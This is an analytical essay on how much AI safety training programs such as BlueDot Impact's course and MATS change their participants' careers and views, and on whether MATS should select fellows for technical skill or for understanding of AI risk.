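Staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for work motivated by AI safety, and added what they learned from a survey in January 2024. This method is better than a survey alone because it can count people who don't respond. It still requires someone to decide what counts as safety work, and it misses people who have little online presence.

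The denominator is also odd because it counts the 342 offers BlueDot Impact made. BlueDot kept no reliable record of attendance, so some of the 123 people it calls graduates may have attended few sessions or none.

Of the 105 people who had moved into AI safety, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot Impact compared these 20 people's applications with their survey answers and what they did later, and concluded that most of them would not have been working on AI safety without the course. Later in the same post, BlueDot Impact makes this claim about all 20.

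At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000 in total, so its apparent value depends heavily on which of these people it takes credit for:

| People whose move is credited to the course | Number | Share of the 342 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who moved into AI safety | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Everyone with no earlier plan to do so | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | 3% | £13,700 |

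The true number could be lower than 11. ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation after its release in November 2022, so somebody curious enough to apply for an alignment course in January might well have changed career a year later without taking it. On the other hand, the table does not measure whether the course sped up career changes. Some of the 85 told BlueDot Impact that it had helped them find a suitable role sooner, and starting a job a year early is a real effect even if the person would have found one eventually.

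BlueDot Impact could have partly tested whether the course made a difference by searching online for the 108 applicants it turned down for the 2022 course, as it did for those it admitted. They would have been an imperfect comparison group, since they were presumably weaker candidates on average. But if a quarter of them had also been working on AI safety by 2024, the 31-point rise would look much less impressive. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, was therefore too pessimistic in writing in 2024 that people take it because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

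### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four cohorts, which ran from the trial in winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Forty-nine percent of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, and 54% had applied for a job and got past the first interview.

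The calculation used for the Cambridge course gives wide ranges here. The 78% of respondents doing alignment work amount to 56 people. If none of the roughly 85 nonrespondents were doing it, the share among all alumni would be 36%, and if all were, it would be 90%. The range for publications is 31% to 85%. Even the lower figures are high for people who had entered a training program one to three years earlier, so most of the uncertainty is about why they did well.

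Of the alumni MATS asked about a publication, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program. This figure is hard to use because it combines two answers. If half of these alumni chose "possibly" and meant a 20% chance, and the other half chose "probably" and meant 80%, MATS would be responsible for about 39% of the publications. Only 24% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by a month or more.

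Thomas-Walters pointed instead to the 30% of alumni who said they would have come without a stipend, and argued that people that motivated would probably have gone into alignment research anyway. MATS might therefore be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". This is a fair warning about the survey as a whole, but the 30% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. People may be willing to work for nothing because they expect to learn a lot, or because they have savings. Being motivated also doesn't get someone a mentor. Kidd has said that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who can't find anything better.

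*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports what the next cohort said they might have done that winter instead. Fellows could give several answers: 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% named the same with a mentor, and 21% named a job at a technology company outside alignment. Between 24% and 37% therefore mentioned independent alignment research. For them, MATS probably changed the quality or speed of their work more than its subject.

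Alumni also described downsides. One said they would otherwise have learned more programming, and another said they would have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job. A third said the experience had been slightly negative and had slowed their involvement in AI safety. One said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure whether the change was good. This is one of the survey's clearest reports of a teaching effect.

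MATS received 123 replies to a later survey, in 2025, mostly from more recent cohorts. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, its analysis of the survey, treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to respond. Asked how the program had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger résumé or a reference can change someone's career without changing what they know or believe. This is still a teaching effect as defined here, because the program caused it, but it isn't evidence that the graduate came to share the program's views.

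### What came before the programs

Many participants had met the ideas that set their direction years before they joined a program. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds MATS and BlueDot Impact. In 2023 it asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of its staff, lists the common answers. University groups came up 82 times, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours 66 times and Yudkowsky's writing 37 times. SERI MATS came up six times and the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals five times. AI Safety Camp and CHAI aren't on the list.

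The low counts are weak evidence of how much each program affected its participants, because few people had taken part. MATS had admitted perhaps a hundred people by then. Coefficient Giving also found respondents partly through organisations it funded, and some respondents worked on problems other than AI. Some university groups taught the Cambridge curriculum themselves, so their total may include some of its influence. Still, the ranking suggests that much of the persuading happened before anyone applied to an entry program.

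This is consistent with *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which found that twice as many respondents described the camp as a nudge as called it pivotal. Selection therefore probably explains more of the difference between graduates' careers and other people's than teaching does. There is less evidence on whether teaching shaped graduates' research agendas, but that effect is more plausible, because a person can arrive determined to work on AI safety and still have no idea which problem to choose.

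### Deference to mentors

MATS recognised the danger that fellows would defer to their mentors and fail to examine important assumptions, and responded to it in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. If fellows often deferred in this way, the field would gain researchers without gaining independent opinions. If ten fellows adopted the same mentor's forecast, their agreement would look like ten pieces of evidence for it, though there would be only one.

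MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without simply accepting that view. It said fellows spent far more time with one another than with mentors, and it invited seminar speakers who disagreed. One month into the Berkeley stage, each fellow had to submit a plan naming a threat model and explaining how the research would help. From winter 2022–23, separate staff also advised fellows, partly so that fellows could raise problems they wouldn't take to the person evaluating them.

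These are reasonable precautions, and the alumni survey slightly supports the point about peers. Peers were a significant part of the program's value, or the most valuable part, for 82% of respondents, compared with 72% for mentorship. But fellows had strong reasons to agree with their mentors. A mentor's reference could help them get a job, and they had usually applied to that mentor because they already liked the kind of problem the mentor worked on. One alumnus said the most valuable thing about MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which could describe either downloading those models or deferring to them.

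MATS could have tested this without data on rejected applicants by surveying fellows at the start and end of the program. Suppose one mentor puts the chance of gradual takeoff at 90% and another at 20%, and each mentor's fellows start at an average of 50%. If the first group ends at 70% and the second at 35%, the news can't explain the difference, since both groups read the same news. Something within the two streams must have caused it, whether mentors, readings or office mates. MATS would need the first survey because fellows' opinions would already differ according to which mentor they had applied to. Even then, the result wouldn't show whether fellows had weighed their mentor's arguments or just trusted the mentor.

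The Cambridge organisers had a similar concern. They hoped participants would form their own views on which global problems mattered most rather than defer to a consensus in effective altruism. Some participants suggested that discussions should push people to say what they thought and why, so that they would separate what they had learned from what they had concluded themselves.

### Participants who became mentors

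Several people passed through one program and then helped to shape another. CHAI listed Alex Turner, for example, among its participants at the August 2018 workshop with MIRI for research interns. By October 2022 Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, and soon afterwards became a MATS mentor. Turner was still recruiting fellows for summer 2026 with Alex Cloud, as they describe in *Team Shard*.

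At MATS, Turner taught shard theory rather than assistance games, CHAI's central idea. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) uses the theory to explain what people value. When a friend smiles, for instance, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. With enough repetition, this creates an influence on behaviour that is active around friends. An assistance game, by contrast, starts from preferences that are already fixed. Turner had also begun safety research before the August workshop. A research page under the name TurnTrout lists work on low-impact AI starting in spring 2018.

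Neel Nanda's case is better documented. CHAI named Nanda as an intern in 2021, and Nanda was a MATS mentor by winter 2022–23. Nanda's own account, published in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, begins at age 14 with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky that led to LessWrong and effective altruism. A summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours followed. Nanda nearly took a job in finance but decided to spend a year on three AI safety internships, the last at CHAI.

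Nanda described the CHAI internship as "a bit of a mess" because it was remote, eight time zones away and a poor fit. The year as a whole mattered a great deal because it made AI safety feel like a real career with real job offers. But Nanda credits a later job at Anthropic, with Chris Olah as mentor, with showing that interpretability was the right subject. CHAI's direct contribution to training this future MATS mentor therefore seems to have been small, though anyone who saw only the two lists of names could easily conclude otherwise.

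Ryan Kidd was doing a PhD in physics in Queensland when he took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course. After two unsuccessful applications elsewhere, he joined the SERI MATS trial, and later did research with John Wentworth as his mentor. He sent an organiser a document on how to improve the program, was invited to join the team, and has co-led MATS since late 2022. Of seven influences, Kidd ranks his university's effective altruism group first and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* second. He ranks the MATS reading group fifth, crediting it with introducing him to the ideas of Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth, and the research stage last.

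Marius Hobbhahn gives MATS more credit. He had read about AI risk since his first week at university in 2015, and chose his degrees to prepare for safety work. In early 2023 he worked under Hubinger at MATS, where he decided that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build them, and says it definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. Hobbhahn was already committed to AI safety when MATS selected him, but the program seems to have affected what he worked on. Hubinger was already known for work on deceptive alignment, so Hobbhahn may have adopted the priority from him, or may have chosen him as a mentor because of an existing interest in the problem.

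Stories like these show that the programs were connected and that a few graduates gained a lot of influence over later newcomers. We can't tell from them how often this happened or what caused it, because people tell such stories about those who succeeded. At least two of the sixteen people in CHAI's 2021 cohort, Nanda and Erik Jenner, later mentored for MATS. To know whether that is a high number, we would have to follow sixteen similar students whom CHAI turned down.

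## Whether to select for technical skill or for understanding of the risk

*MATS fellow selection* reports that MATS made offers to about 120 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. The figures come from a set of analyses that draw on MATS's application records but name no author and aren't on MATS's website. With about 18 applicants per place, MATS has to decide which qualities matter most.

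Technical skill is the ability to carry out research, such as writing and debugging code, running experiments on trained models, or proving theorems. Understanding of the risk is the ability to explain the main arguments for and against the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and to use them to judge whether a project would help.

Many applicants have some technical skill and some understanding of the risk, but two hypothetical applicants show the difference. An engineer has trained large models for five years and finds alignment research technically interesting, but has never cared whether AI could kill people. A philosophy graduate has read Yudkowsky, Christiano and their critics closely, but can't train even a small network without help. In the first week, the engineer could give a mentor working code, while the graduate might notice that the project wouldn't reduce the risk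 even if it succeeded.

Someone can understand the arguments about AI risk well and reject them, or accept them and still take a better-paid job making AI more capable.

### The November 2025 argument about MATS

The argument began in the comments on Ryan Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd reported that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and called for more people to start training programs and research organisations. He added in the comments that MATS had raised its admission standards with every cohort for four years.

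Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the quality of the median participant had obviously been falling. By the end of a program, he wrote, half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". They might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but he thought they contributed less to the field.

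Kidd said that the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience. Mentors' ratings, coding test scores and job placements had all improved, and the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. He thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, which Kidd welcomed. The acceptance rate didn't persuade Habryka. He worried that MATS was attracting people who mainly wanted prestigious, highly paid jobs, and he was right that a falling acceptance rate can't settle the question, because a program with that problem would also get more applications per place.

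Lermen, who attended MATS in summer 2023 and summer 2025, discussed Habryka's criticism in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*. Lermen thought it was "sadly somewhat true" because some people in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about extinction. But Lermen believed most of that cohort was very concerned, and a poll suggested that a significant minority had pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book on the danger. Lermen remembered the most strongly convinced fellows as exceptions in both cohorts, so this account is weak evidence that concern fell between 2023 and 2025.

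### A closed-book test

Lermen proposed that applicants answer some basic questions without the internet or a language model. They would explain why training an AI by reward could make it seek power, why training might give it strange preferences, why something smarter than people would or would not be dangerous, and why we should or should not expect to get only one real chance at alignment.

A good answer about power might repeat Christiano's point that training can favour an AI that seeks influence. On the last question, an applicant might argue that engineers can correct a weak AI's mistakes, but that a mistake could be permanent if the AI is strong enough to resist correction. Someone who expected gradual takeoff could reply that slightly weaker systems would reveal most mistakes in time to fix them. Lermen's wording allows either answer, so a marker who gave points for the conclusion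 would unfairly favour one view of takeoff.

Lermen suspected that someone with a deep understanding of the risk and no technical skill was more valuable than someone with good skills and no understanding. A program could admit people for skill and teach them the arguments, since the Cambridge course covered its core material in about 34 hours and becoming a good engineer takes much longer. But Lermen doubted that a short course would be enough for anyone who had not yet seen the danger. MATS's attempts were also discouraging, as Kidd said that its strategy workshops and reading groups generally had low engagement compared with its seminars.

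### The case for technical skill

One commenter in Lermen's thread thought the field might once have needed people who could compare Christiano's plans with Yudkowsky's, but that by 2025 most senior researchers had more good ideas than they could carry out. The commenter also thought the work had become harder, because researchers needed complex training setups to keep up with the AI they were studying, and added that people with no technical skill would have poorly grounded opinions even about strategy.

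Others replied that researchers had long had more ideas than time to pursue them, but that the field still lacked ideas likely to solve alignment. The commenter answered that "good" meant useful and feasible, and that many small advances might get close enough to a solution. If that is right, a program should look for people who can make them. If alignment needs an idea nobody has had yet, more engineers will mostly speed up work that can't succeed. The argument about whom to admit is therefore partly the older one between prosaic alignment and agent foundations.

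The same commenter pointed out that people can do useful work without believing in extinction risk, for example by building software tools for alignment researchers. This seems true of well-defined tasks. An electrician can wire a hospital without knowing any medicine if someone else has decided where the operating theatre goes.

A test of basic arguments would also be easy to game. Banning language models from the exam wouldn't stop an applicant from using one to memorise four good answers the night before. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, which covers the summer 2026 cohort, reports that people who cheated on a test of research judgement scored high, but that mentors rarely chose them. A test that people can game does less harm when mentors make a separate judgement afterwards. An applicant who memorised the answers would also at least have encountered the arguments.

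Finally, the commenter argued that mentors should choose their own fellows, and that MATS should influence the result mainly through its choice of mentors. Mentors know best what their projects need. The commenter later conceded, though, that mentors may care too much about finishing the current project, and that MATS could balance this by looking for people likely to reduce the risk over the long term. The commenter thought MATS had enough applicants to do this without giving up much technical skill.

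The commenter guessed that there were 100 applicants per place. An acceptance rate of 4.3% implies about 23, but the point still holds. Suppose skill follows a bell curve and MATS takes the best 120 of 2,200 applicants. Their average skill would be about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean of the pool. If a test of understanding first removed half the applicants, regardless of skill, MATS would take the best 120 of 1,100, and their average would be about 1.7. The real loss would be smaller because applications measure skill imperfectly, but larger if the best engineers tended to fail the test.

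One MATS mentor wanted a third quality in applicants, a desire to understand deeply how intelligence works. Most projects at a recent poster session had struck the mentor as shallow. Fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. For the next cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking.

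The case for technical skill may also weaken as AI improves. Lermen argued that AI could already do much of the implementation in research, which made judgement about what to work on more valuable. Kidd partly agreed, and expected mentors to value knowledge of strategy more as AI took over some of the experimental work.

### Motivation and work on AI capabilities

Critics of selecting for skill alone worried most about what fellows would do after they left. One argued that somebody indifferent to the risk will take the highest-paying job, which won't be building tools for alignment research. The first commenter objected that people also work out of curiosity or pride. The critic replied that building more powerful AI satisfies both motives more easily. MATS can't control its fellows' later careers, so its best way to influence those careers is probably to choose people for their motives.

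I think the most persuasive argument against admitting an engineer who is indifferent to the risk is that MATS would give that person publications, contacts and a reference, all of which would also help them apply to a team that works on AI capabilities.

A commenter on Kidd's essay, who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, had seen a similar case. The participant whom the commenter most clearly influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd replied that, by his estimate, only about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at frontier AI companies.

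It's less clear that a test of understanding would prevent such careers. One participant in Lermen's thread thought people who really understood the arguments would be much less likely to take such jobs, but offered no data. Habryka's own comments provide a counterexample. He named the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind as the central examples of founders in AI safety, and they went on to build some of the most capable AI in the world. Someone can pass a test of the arguments and still conclude that it would be better to build the technology first.

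Habryka later narrowed his claim, saying he had been thinking partly of whom he would hire at Lightcone and felt much less strongly that everyone in the field had to care about extinction risk. He could imagine being excited about a program like MATS that aimed instead at an ambitious understanding of intelligence.

### A lower average with a wider spread

Another commenter suggested that the early cohorts could have been more valuable even if they were worse on average. MATS had selected early fellows more for their engagement with a niche field, and later ones more for coding skill, so the early fellows might have varied more and included more exceptional researchers. This matters if a few people do most of the good, as *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* assumes when it attributes most of the program's expected impact to the most promising applicants.

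In an invented example, research ability follows a bell curve among both early and later fellows. Early fellows average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and later fellows average 55 with a standard deviation of 10. The cohort sizes are those of winter 2022–23 and summer 2026.

| Ability above | Share of early fellows | Share of later fellows | Number among 58 early fellows | Number among 120 later fellows |
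|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 31% | 14.6 | 37.0 |
| 65 | 16% | 16% | 9.2 | 19.0 |
| 70 | 9% | 7% | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

An early fellow is nearly four times as likely as a later one to score above 80, even though the early group's average is lower. A higher share of the early group also scores above 70, but the later group is larger and so has more people above that score. So even if the early fellows did vary more, whether they included more exceptional researchers depends on the score that counts as exceptional and on how much MATS has grown.

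The commenter offered no data and described the idea as about 80% armchair reasoning and the rest observation of different cohorts. Lermen's recollection fits the idea: the 2023 cohort had both more people who impressed Lermen and more who seemed very incompetent. But this is one person's impression of two cohorts, neither among the first three.

MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives mentors' ratings, out of 10, for four later cohorts:

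| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average | Middle half of ratings | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.2 | 6.4–8.1 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.3 | 6.5–8.0 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.2 | 6.6–7.8 | 25% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 93 | 7.5 | 6.8–8.3 | 40% |

The three cohorts that had finished when Kidd and Habryka argued show neither the steady improvement Kidd claimed nor the decline Habryka claimed. The spread narrowed and then widened again. The table leaves out the earliest fellows, so it doesn't test the claim about them.

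The ratings also can't show whether understanding fell while skill rose. The table averages mentors' ratings of each fellow's technical knowledge, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single general impression explained 60–70% of the variation in the four ratings, so mentors may not have judged each quality separately. The mentors also changed, and Habryka wanted to see ratings broken down by mentor because a new mentor who cared only about machine learning could give high marks to someone an earlier mentor would have rejected.

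A simpler explanation for any decline in engagement, suggested by one person in the discussion of Kidd's essay, is that the first MATS cohorts drew on people who had been interested in safety for years. Once those people had taken part, later and larger cohorts had to include more newcomers.

### What MATS asked for in 2026

MATS now puts less emphasis on what newcomers already know about AI safety. In 2022, its ideal applicant understood the field about as well as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals. In winter 2023–24, MATS still recommended that level of knowledge but encouraged people without it to apply anyway. By 2026, it was telling applicants that "prior AI safety experience is not required". The contrast with 2022 is a little misleading, because the earlier text described an ideal applicant and the newer one describes who may apply.

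*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* openly describes the program's aim as reducing risks from unaligned AI and invites people from a wide range of backgrounds. But the title of MATS's front page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, is much gentler than the message Lermen wanted, that AI could kill literally everyone. Lermen hoped that bluntness would put off people who only wanted to improve their CVs. Someone replied that most general audiences would just laugh nervously.

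For applicants who wanted to do experimental research in summer 2026, language models graded their materials and produced a skill score:

score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical part, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The research part counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, at 85% if it was in a neighbouring area, and at 60% if it was in a distant one.

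Suppose the indifferent engineer scores 70 out of 100 for research in a neighbouring area, 90 for technical skill and 60 for soft skills, for a total of about 70. The philosophy graduate scores 50 for research in a distant area, 20 for technical skill and 80 for soft skills, for a total of 34. The formula has no separate term for understanding of the risk, so the graduate would do better to apply for one of the policy or theory tracks.

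MATS also asked applicants to rank several AI risks and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' choices. Mentors listed 15.1% of the best-scoring fifth of applicants as people they wanted, compared with 3.8% of the worst-scoring fifth.

The next table shows how well each measure separated the applicants on mentors' lists from the rest. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant on a list scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't, so 50% is no better than guessing. The right-hand column covers only applicants for experimental research, as does the skill score's figure in the left-hand column.

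| Measure | All applicants | Applicants who reached the mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Skill score | 82% | 68% |
| Match with the reference ranking of risks | 65% | 61% |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 60% | 57% |
| Number of kinds of earlier involvement | 53% | 52% |

Among all applicants, the skill score looks like a far better predictor of selection than the question about risks, partly because MATS used the score to decide who reached the mentors. Among applicants who reached them, it was only modestly better. Earlier involvement made little difference, which suggests that MATS followed what it told applicants about experience. Connections may still have helped, since references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references did.

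However, the question about risks is a poor test of understanding. Applicants would lose points for giving a different order, even with excellent reasons, and would gain points by guessing what MATS wanted to hear. The question measures agreement more than Lermen's questions would. It also adds little to the skill score. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that combining the two raised the figure in the right-hand column by about three percentage points, and the true gain could be zero.

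MATS introduced a coding test in winter 2023–24, when 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. In three later cohorts, a high score made admission more likely but had almost no relation to how mentors rated fellows' work, probably in part because mentors rated only the people who got in. The result is also weak evidence about technical skill more broadly, since a general programming test covers only part of what research requires. *MATS fellow selection* recommended giving the coding test less weight or dropping it, and keeping the question about risks. In an internal MATS memo, Chris Ackerman had argued for filtering more aggressively on applicants' commitment to AI safety.
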